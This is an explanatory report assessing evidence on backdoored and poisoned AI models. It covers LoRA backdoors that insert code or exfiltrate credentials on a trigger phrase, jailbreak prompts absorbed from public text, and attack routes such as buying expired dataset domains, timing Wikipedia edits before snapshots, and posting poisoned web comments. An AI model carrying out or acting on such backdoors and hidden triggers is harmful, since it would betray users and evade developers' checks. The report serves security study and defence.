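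Mada altered two Qwen coding models and one each from OpenAI, IBM and Cohere using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Most runs used 2,500 examples of a model fixing a security flaw. In 802 of them, the code came from the Linux kernel and the fix included an extra line that writes "Hacked" to the system log. The other 1,698 fixes were clean.

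The clean examples determined how narrow the trigger was. In 787 of them, Mada put the same kinds of flaws into other C programs, including competing operating systems such as FreeBSD. Without these examples, a model might have learned to add the line to any C code, which a user would soon notice.

Mada then gave each model 941 new requests to fix a flaw. The five models added the line in all 613 kernel cases and in none of the 328 others, and they fixed the original flaw every time. The unaltered models never added the line. Of the kernel cases, 463 used files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had not simply memorised file names.

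These are the best measurements from any of the four demonstrations, but the test was narrow. The 463 cases came from only four files. The training data was hand-built, and the two sample patches in Mada's post are short, generic functions under real kernel file names. Every test also used the training format, a bug report followed by code to repair. Mada reports no tests resembling a developer's real session, which might include a long conversation and dozens of files. Even for requests like those tested, finding no false triggers in 328 attempts is statistically compatible with the model printing "Hacked" in the wrong project on up to about 0.9% of requests.

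The payload was deliberately easy to see. Mada believes an attacker could train a model to add subtle vulnerabilities instead, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this. A subtle flaw has to fit the surrounding code and still be exploitable, so it would have to be different each time, which is harder to learn than one fixed line.

### Chaos Labs' one-day backdoor

Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, used a simpler trigger and a more dangerous payload. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg describes training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, with LoRA and then merging the adapter into the model's weights. The team connected the model to Pi, a program that lets a language model read files and run commands. When the user types "summarize today's meetings", the model uses Pi to collect passwords and a record of the session and send them to an outside server.

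This trigger is less advanced than AISLE's in that it is a fixed phrase. But an office worker might well say it to an assistant, so an attacker would not need to get a strange code word into the conversation.

Goldberg gives no success rate and describes the model's behaviour without the trigger as "(relatively) normal". In an earlier version of the post, Chaos Labs showed the model reading a harmless test file that the team had planted. The later version shows it collecting credentials and sending them to a placeholder web address. Together, these demonstrations show that a backdoored model can request a harmful action, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it would do so.

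### A contest to find hidden triggers

The makers of these four models revealed their triggers. In February 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, published backdoored models and challenged the public to find the triggers. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights each, and a much smaller one served as a warm-up. Contestants could download the weights and also query the large models over the internet, according to one contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

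*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports, from the organisers' results, that about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor. Three people worked out the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two. The contestants had a big advantage over ordinary users because they knew each model had a backdoor.

The contest also shows how hard it can be to keep a trigger narrow. The warm-up model was supposed to respond to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often responded when someone merely mentioned pi. Mada's near-miss examples were meant to prevent this kind of mistake.

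The organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours on the three large models. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would be $40,000. A serious attacker could still afford this, but it is far more than AISLE's $30. The other demonstrations were cheap, but they used simple backdoors in mostly smaller models, and none of their makers had to hide the trigger from a crowd of people searching for it.

### From a working backdoor to a working attack

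Several of these researchers had a commercial interest in the threat. Huynh and Hardouin ended their post with a waiting list for AICert, a Mithril tool for proving where a model came from, and Hugging Face's spokesperson told Vice that Mithril's framing worked as an advertisement. Mada's post promotes AISLE's security platform, and Chaos Labs sells risk-management products. These interests give them a reason to stress the danger, but don't make their results false. BadSeek's developer promoted no product and released the code, data and weights, so anyone can check that model.

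The demonstrations show convincingly that one person with one rented GPU can put a simple backdoor into a capable open-weight model. They provide less direct evidence that benchmarks miss backdoors, because only PoisonGPT reported a standard benchmark result, and that benchmark was unrelated to the edit. A stronger reason to expect benchmarks to miss backdoors is that they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

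None of the four shows that strangers would adopt such a model. PoisonGPT imitated a trusted name and attracted about 40 downloads, probably from curious researchers. BadSeek's page showed 1,040 downloads in a month in November 2025, but it was titled "Backdoored Model", so they do not show that anyone was fooled. The fake OpenAI repository of May 2026 may have reached far more people, but its malware needed to run only once, whereas a backdoored model has to be good enough for the victim to keep using it until the trigger appears.

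The trigger then has to appear in the right place. For AISLE's backdoor to matter, someone who works on the Linux kernel would have to choose the altered model over the original and all its competitors, then use it to write a patch. The harmful line would have to get past that person and the kernel's reviewers, and the attacker would still need a way to profit from it. Mada's 100% success rate applies only after the first two steps, when the model has been given kernel code.

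## Have attackers poisoned learning systems that were in use?

Attackers have tried to poison working systems many times, and in a few cases they probably changed what a system did. Spammers have sent false reports to Gmail's filter, someone flooded a malware-sharing site with altered ransomware, and a network of pro-Russian websites publishes millions of articles that AI chatbots sometimes cite. The evidence for the attempts is much better than the evidence for their effects. Nobody has reported a backdoor in any of these cases. The attackers wanted the system to behave differently for every user, so a secret trigger would not have helped them.

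### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American, on Twitter in March 2016. Its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Within hours, users got it to post racist messages. Microsoft deleted the worst of them, then took Tay offline less than 16 hours after launch, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

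Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users who had exploited a vulnerability. Statt notes in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* that Lee did not explain the vulnerability in detail. Many people believed that users of the message board 4chan were responsible.

eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted its users and later produced offensive remarks of its own. A bot can repeat a sentence without learning from it, so only the later remarks could be a sign of poisoning. Those remarks suggest that the abuse had changed either the model or a store of past conversations it drew on, but Lee's explanation doesn't make clear which. Tay is good evidence that a hostile crowd can ruin a chatbot within a day, but weaker evidence that this crowd did it through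 training data.

### False reports to Gmail's spam filter

Spammers have a more direct interest in what a system learns, because they earn money when their messages get through. A spam filter learns from labelled examples, and some of the labels come from users who report messages as spam or not spam. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how advanced spam groups tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

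A much simpler filter than Gmail's shows how this could work. Suppose that it judges a web link by the share of messages containing the link that carry the label "spam", and that it has 1,000 such messages, all labelled spam. If an attacker adds 1,500 copies labelled "not spam", the share falls from 100% to

1,000 / 2,500 = 40%,

and the filter may start to let the link through. If the filter counts at most five reports from each account and the attacker has 20 accounts, the share falls only to 1,000 / 1,100, or about 91%.

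Bursztein recommends such a limit and two checks on each new version of a filter. The developer can run the new version beside the old one on the same traffic and look for large differences, and can refuse to release it if it fails on a fixed set of known examples. Neither check is likely to catch a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Bursztein led Google's anti-abuse research team, so this is a first-hand account of the attempts. He does not report that any of them changed which messages reached people's inboxes. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already shown in the laboratory that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make another filter, SpamBayes, useless. Gmail was a harder target because it combined several classifiers with a system that tracked senders' reputations.

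### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a site where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how various antivirus products classify it. Security firms also learn about new malware from the uploads. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, which reproduces the case from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, researchers at the security firm McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. They found that many samples had arrived on the site within a short time.

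All the samples had the same compile time, the timestamp a program gets when it is built. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, someone had used a tool called metame to turn one file into many variants by rewriting its code. Some could not run, but antivirus products still classified them as ransomware.

An early version of the MITRE entry, *added VirusTotal case-study*, concludes that these mutants poisoned the data that machine-learning models use to recognise the ransomware. They may have, but the published observations don't prove it. A product whose model had never trained on the mutants might still label a broken file as ransomware because it shares code with the working version. To show an effect, someone would have to compare a vendor's model before and after it trained on the uploads and find, for instance, that it had begun to flag harmless programs.

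PromptRiskDB lists the attacker as unknown. The motive is also unclear, because someone testing how well antivirus products recognise altered malware might have uploaded the same files.

### The Pravda network

The largest campaign aimed at language models is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes an audit of the network's influence by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Viginum, a French government agency, had traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

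The sites publish about 3.6 million articles a year but have few readers. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, inferred that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". This shows that Russian propagandists had discussed the idea, but NewsGuard quotes no such statement from the people who run the Pravda sites, so the claim about their purpose remains an inference, though a reasonable one.

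NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it gave every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a prompt intended to make it write misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither. When NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six of the ten chatbots accepted that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network, which had never been available in Ukraine.

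The headline figure does not measure the network's own influence. It corresponds to 151 false answers, but only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article with a false claim, and some of those 56 debunked the claim. At least 95 of the false answers had no such link. Some of these came from two chatbots that never cited sources. But the network copies its claims from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claim on another site.

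### Why the audits disagree

Other researchers soon got a much lower figure. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim.

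They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as misinformation even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules do classify an answer as "misinformation" if it repeats a claim "only with a caveat urging caution". A reader who saw the caveat might not have believed the claim.

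Alyukov and colleagues attributed the links to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. All 34 links came from answers to very specific questions, which either came from NewsGuard or were written by the researchers to match Pravda stories. None came from answers to the researchers' three questions about well-known false claims. They argue that if the network had successfully groomed the models, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all kinds of question.

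This argument works against the idea that the network has changed chatbots' views of the war in general, but it is less convincing as evidence against deliberate manipulation. An organisation that publishes some 10,000 articles a day, many of them about events that never happened, will be the main source on those events. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create a data void on purpose. Their 416 answers also came from only 13 questions, and a different 13 might have given a rather different percentage.

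NewsGuard's own results improved as well. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots failed to counter Pravda claims 24% of the time, compared with about 52% in March. Both figures include answers that neither repeated nor debunked the claim. The chatbots may have improved, or the May claims may have been easier. In November 2025, a writer for UTS (2025) tested ChatGPT and Copilot on two of the original false claims, including the one about Truth Social, and both chatbots rejected them.

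The measurements from 2026 differ just as widely. Demos, a British think tank, examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. Another 31% used the outlet's narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% refuted them.

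GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate. GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage, such as Russia's supposed capture of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated one of these claims in 70% of its answers and Mistral Large in 71%, based on 128 answers each. But Claude presented the claim as true in only 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%. Therefore, about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's told the user that a contested claim was true.

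In the largest study, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) automatically generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from ordinary news about Ukraine, then collected nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the question was about one, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions.

| Audit | What the questions were about | Answers | Share repeating or supporting the claim |
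|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Well-known and obscure Kremlin-linked claims | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned Russian outlet | 3,000 | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70%, often with a warning |
| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Kremlin narratives and ordinary news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

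These results can all be true, because a chatbot does well when many reliable sources have covered a subject and badly when almost the only sources are Russian. An auditor can therefore get a high or low figure by choosing the questions. Greene and Shapiro give the best idea of what a typical user might see, because their sample was large and included ordinary questions, but no audit in the table used a record of what people actually ask.

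### Training data or live web search?

A chatbot can pick up a false claim in two ways. Its developer may have trained it on a page that contains the claim, so that the claim is stored in the model's weights. Or the chatbot may find the page in a web search while it is answering and repeat the claim. Only the first is training-data poisoning. The second leaves the model unchanged, and the developer can block the site at any time.

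At least some of the false answers in NewsGuard's audit came from live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, about two weeks before NewsGuard published the audit. Developers do not normally train and release a new model that quickly, so the chatbot must have found the article on the web. NewsGuard describes the network as infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits this explanation, but later in the same report it describes LLM grooming as a way of saturating the training data.

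Answers without links are harder to explain. The model may have learned the claim in training, or it may have searched without showing its sources, as GDI found Claude sometimes did. It may also have agreed with a leading question without any prior exposure to the claim. An auditor could test for this by switching off web search and including some newly invented false claims. If the model still accepted the Pravda claims much more often than the invented ones, it probably learned them in training. NewsGuard's audit used neither control.

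There is some evidence that the network's articles have reached collections that developers use for training. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, searched for them in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly release, which has about two billion items, they would make up about one item in 50,000.

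Wikipedia is another possible route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages. A Wikipedia sentence based on a Pravda article might carry the article's claims into a model's training data, although a link alone does not add the article's text.

Nobody has shown that a deployed model learned anything from these pages. To test whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, had memorised propaganda, DFRLab gave it the openings of articles and checked whether it could continue them word for word. It reproduced most of an article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine. But Meta had stopped collecting the model's training data in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so the test could not settle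 the question for Pravda.

A page in Common Crawl may never reach a model, because developers remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training. In the same experiment, DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any content from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although the site had nearly 10,000 pages in Common Crawl in 2023. Some developers also exclude specific propaganda sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a multilingual model's developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data.

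Blocking the sites during a web search may not be enough either. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Other websites may have repeated the claims by then.

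### State media can change a model without an attack

There is stronger evidence that propaganda affects models through their training data, but it comes from China's ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public training dataset, for text from two collections of Chinese state-coordinated news. They found long matching passages in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the dataset's Chinese-language documents. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

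They then tested whether such text could change a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2 13B, which had little Chinese in its original training data, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. After training on 6,400 articles, the model's answers about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

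Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on commercial models, so the researchers looked for indirect signs. Several commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from state-coordinated media, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. The researchers also asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human judges found the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the project's website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*. Ordinary differences between Chinese and English writing could explain part of that gap. Waight and colleagues accept that none of their studies is decisive alone, but argue that state influence on training data best explains the combined results.

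They also believe that the influence has so far been unintentional, because governments wrote the material for human readers. The influence shows that a large enough body of text can shift the opinions in a model's answers, which may encourage attackers. But a small group would find it far harder than a state with thousands of newspapers to produce that much text and get other sites to copy it.

### Poisoning as a protest

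Some people poison data because they object to AI companies using it. In January 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool for artists who do not want companies to train on their work. It slightly changes an image so that a person still sees, for example, a dog, but a model trained on the image learns features of a cat. In laboratory tests, fewer than 100 of these images were enough to distort what a model drew for a particular prompt.

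Press reports in January 2026 described Poison Fountain, a project whose anonymous organisers ask website owners to feed subtly faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. The organisers hoped to exploit a recent finding that a small number of documents can affect even a large model.

Both projects show that people will poison training data openly and without payment. There seems to be no documented case of either damaging a deployed model. Developers can discard images that don't match their captions, test code by running it before training on it, and block known sources of bad data. The projects might still partly achieve their aim by making these checks more expensive.

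### How close these cases come to a backdoor

None of the campaigns above would have gained much from a secret trigger. A spammer wants the filter to pass spam every day, and a propagandist wants as many people as possible to read the false claim. The Volnoye claim appears only in answer to certain questions, much as PoisonGPT's false answer did, but anyone who asks about the village may get it. The lack of a secret trigger also makes such campaigns easier to discover, because a researcher can find the effect by asking ordinary questions.

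The campaigns show that hostile groups will try to influence what a system learns when doing so takes little effort and benefits them directly. Reporting a message as "not spam" takes one click, and the Pravda sites mostly copy and translate other people's articles. A backdoor takes more planning, since the attacker must also get the trigger into the finished model's input later.

Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, may have produced something closer to a backdoor. Enthusiasts post many of them on public websites, and in 2025 some reported that newer models had absorbed the text. In one account, a short reference to prompts they had left in public code repositories months earlier was enough to make a DeepSeek model stop refusing requests. In another, the name of Pliny, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, had a similar effect on xAI's Grok 4.

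If these accounts are right, the models learned a trigger from public text, and at least in the DeepSeek case someone had put it there on purpose. But the public evidence is mostly sample conversations. The DeepSeek chatbot could search the web, so it may have read the prompts during the conversation. A poorly protected model might also have complied without any reference to them. A convincing test would run the model with no web access and compare the supposed trigger with unrelated names and phrases of the same length. It would also need to show that the trigger had no effect on a version of the model from before the jailbreak text went online.

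## Could an outsider plant a backdoor through training data?

An outsider probably could, if the backdoor were simple, but nobody has publicly shown it working from start to finish on a model that people use. An attacker who wanted to do deliberately what the jailbreak enthusiasts may have done would have to complete five steps:

1. Get poisoned text or images into the data that a developer collects.
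2. Get them past the developer's filters.
3. Have the model learn the link between the trigger and the payload.
4. Have that link survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.
5. Get the trigger into the finished model's input.

Researchers have tested each step, but seldom more than two or three together, and usually on models far smaller than today's best.

### Buying a place in an image dataset

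Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that an attacker could change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do it.

One attack works on image datasets such as LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million web addresses, each with a caption. Storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the dataset therefore downloads each picture from its original site, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list. By then, some owners have let their domain names expire. An attacker can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the listed address. The attacker can't change the caption, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

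At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they returned only an error message. In a separate test on their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of LAION-400M) and trained a model on the altered dataset. In 60% of attempts, the model misclassified a picture chosen in advance. This attack is narrower than a backdoor because it affects only that picture, while a backdoor affects any picture with a trigger.

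Carlini and colleagues also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one domain that returned advertisements, but no sign of a malicious attack.

Six of the datasets now publish a cryptographic checksum for each picture, and the most popular download tool can verify it. The check blocks this attack, but it is optional and also rejects many harmless pictures. When the researchers downloaded a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million pictures again in 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their originals. Sites often resize or re-encode pictures for innocent reasons, so requiring a match would have discarded 62% of the pictures still online. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include checksums.

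### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

The other attack uses Wikipedia, where editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Developers don't train on the live site, however. They use snapshots, which Wikipedia starts on the 1st and 20th of each month. A snapshot takes nearly a day and goes through the articles in a fixed order, at a similar pace each time. If the last snapshot began at time s and reached an article at time a, and the next begins at s′, it will reach that article at about

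a′ ≈ s′ + (a − s).

An attacker who can predict when a Wikipedia snapshot will copy an article can edit the article shortly beforehand. Even if an editor removes the change an hour later, the snapshot keeps it. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time to within about 30 minutes. From records of how quickly editors had undone past changes, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and they note that Wikipedia would probably ban an attacker long before the edits reached that share. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues recommend copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that editors can clean it.

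How much training data an attacker could poison through Wikipedia depends on Wikipedia's share of the dataset. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) calculated that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of one open dataset, because Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of it. In Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, so poisoning 6.5% of Wikipedia would affect about 0.004% of the dataset. The two Wikipedia shares are not strictly comparable, since the Dolma 3 figure counts documents, but Wikipedia is a small part of the newest collections.

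### From a web comment to a training set

Most training text comes from ordinary websites, and the Pravda network has already got tens of thousands of articles into Common Crawl by running its own. An attacker could also post comments on other people's. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comment sections on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran them through the tools that produced Dolma 3. The step that extracts plain text from a web page kept 71.9% of the comments. Filters for format, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. For a page chosen at random, the chance of success is

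0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

The first factor only reflects the many pages where nobody can comment. An attacker who skipped those pages would succeed with about 4% of comments (0.719 × 0.055). To avoid harming real sites, the researchers posted only to test sites on their own machines, so they did not measure how many comments spam filters or moderators would remove. The true rate is therefore probably lower.

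An attack's success also depends on the type of poison. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish, but about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose survived. Poison placed in advertisements failed completely because Common Crawl's saved copy of a page does not include their text.

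All these figures come from one open set of tools, and the leading AI companies may collect and filter data quite differently.

### How much poison a model needs

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poison needed as a percentage of that text. Zhang and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each. They poisoned 0.1% of the tokens and tested four attacks, which aimed to make a model produce gibberish, reveal the text of a private prompt, obey harmful requests, or favour one product or false fact over another. The first three attacks used a trigger. After further training on clean data, every effect except obedience to harmful requests was still measurable. The gibberish backdoor,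 which researchers call a denial-of-service attack, survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

Poisoning a later stage of training took a larger share of the data. Developers often pay people to choose the better of two answers, train a "reward model" to imitate those choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) considered a dishonest worker who adds a trigger word to harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the choices, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy on requests with the trigger from 75% to 44%. But the backdoor reliably carried over to the language model only when the attacker had mislabelled about 5% of the choices. The attacker also has to be hired, so someone who only publishes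 text online could not attempt this.

An attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, even as models grow, according to a joint study by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Large models had looked safe on the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data. If a model trains on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% is 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could publish. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text, at about 20 tokens per weight. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each of which began with a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger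 (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens.

The measure of success was perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a piece of text is. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had clearly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows how small a share that was.

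| Model size (weights) | Training text (tokens) | Share from 250 poisoned documents | About one token in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 330,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 620,000 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20, yet the attack worked about as well. A plausible explanation is that each poisoned document pushes the weights a little towards linking the trigger to the backdoor behavior, while clean text almost never contains the trigger and so does little to push them back. Larger models also learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison to learn the backdoor, because packing many poisoned documents into the same step made each document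 less effective.

The older percentages are compatible with this. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens was a million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 that worked here. Percentages still matter for other kinds of damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that a model's general quality falls further as the share of corrupted text grows.

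At Graf and colleagues' success rate of one in 25, an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get one onto each of 250 training pages. A spammer with automated tools could post that many. But the comments in Graf and colleagues' test averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of the documents in the other study, and nobody has shown that so little text would be enough to plant a backdoor.

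### Does the fixed number hold for other backdoors?

Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that the result may not extend to larger models or more harmful behaviour. A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance, and this behaviour is unusually easy to teach because any nonsense output counts.

Souly and colleagues tested two other payloads. In one experiment, they continued training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight chat model, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. In both, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the amount of clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The second payload is more dangerous, but the attacker would need access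 to the fine-tuning data, which developers usually select more carefully than web text.

*Homeopathic Learning*, published in November 2026, suggests that a fixed number of poisoned examples is not always enough as the amount of clean data grows. Its backdoor made a model answer in German when talking to someone called Michael. With 1,500 poisoned fine-tuning examples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% as the clean data grew to 400,000 examples. With 500, more clean data weakened the backdoor. The threshold was also sharp, since with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. An attacker who can't see the training process would have to guess the threshold and publish well over that number of poisoned examples.

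The most important extension concerns agents, which are models that can run commands. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. Once a model had memorised that one line, the attacker could change what the payload did at any time by rewriting the script.

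They poisoned 0.1% of the text and then trained the models on clean data to work as command-line agents. When a request contained a certain kind of folder name, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests. That measure makes the backdoor sound more reliable than it may be. If every request had an 8% chance of success on each attempt, the score would be

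1 − 0.92³² ≈ 93%.

The researchers chose it because an attacker may get many attempts and need only one success. Without the trigger, the models almost never produced the command.

At 0.1%, this attack used about half a million poisoned documents, far more than 250. The researchers also tried 2,500 documents, with a different trigger that was harder to teach. The 4-billion-weight model then produced the command at least once in 32 attempts for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for the same trigger with the full amount of poison. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run. So a small number of documents can make a dangerous backdoor work occasionally, but there is no evidence yet that 250, or even 2,500, can make one reliable.

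### Can a backdoor survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a model further on conversations, human preferences and practical tasks. If this post-training erased backdoors, planting poisoned text on the web would achieve little.

The best-known evidence that later training might not remove a backdoor is the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. It produced the model Mada mentioned, whose trigger was the year 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), neither further training on good examples nor reinforcement learning reliably removed the backdoor. Adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train against them, sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

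Later work has made that result look less general. Attempts to repeat it with Llama models had mixed results. Safety training mostly removed the backdoor from one 70-billion-parameter model but left it in another that differed only in how the researchers had planted it. Training the models to talk like pirates suppressed the backdoor in most cases, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that later fine-tuning erased some backdoors in agents, weakened others and left others intact.

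In all these experiments, the researchers planted the backdoor by fine-tuning a model that had already finished pretraining. An outsider who poisons the web has to plant it during pretraining and can't control the training that follows. Zhang and colleagues tested four backdoors planted during pretraining. The one closest to a safety risk, which was meant to make the model answer harmful requests, did not survive later training. With the trigger, the model often produced incoherent text instead of a harmful answer. The researchers thought their models might have been too weak to learn the full behaviour, so the failure doesn't prove that a more capable model would be safe.

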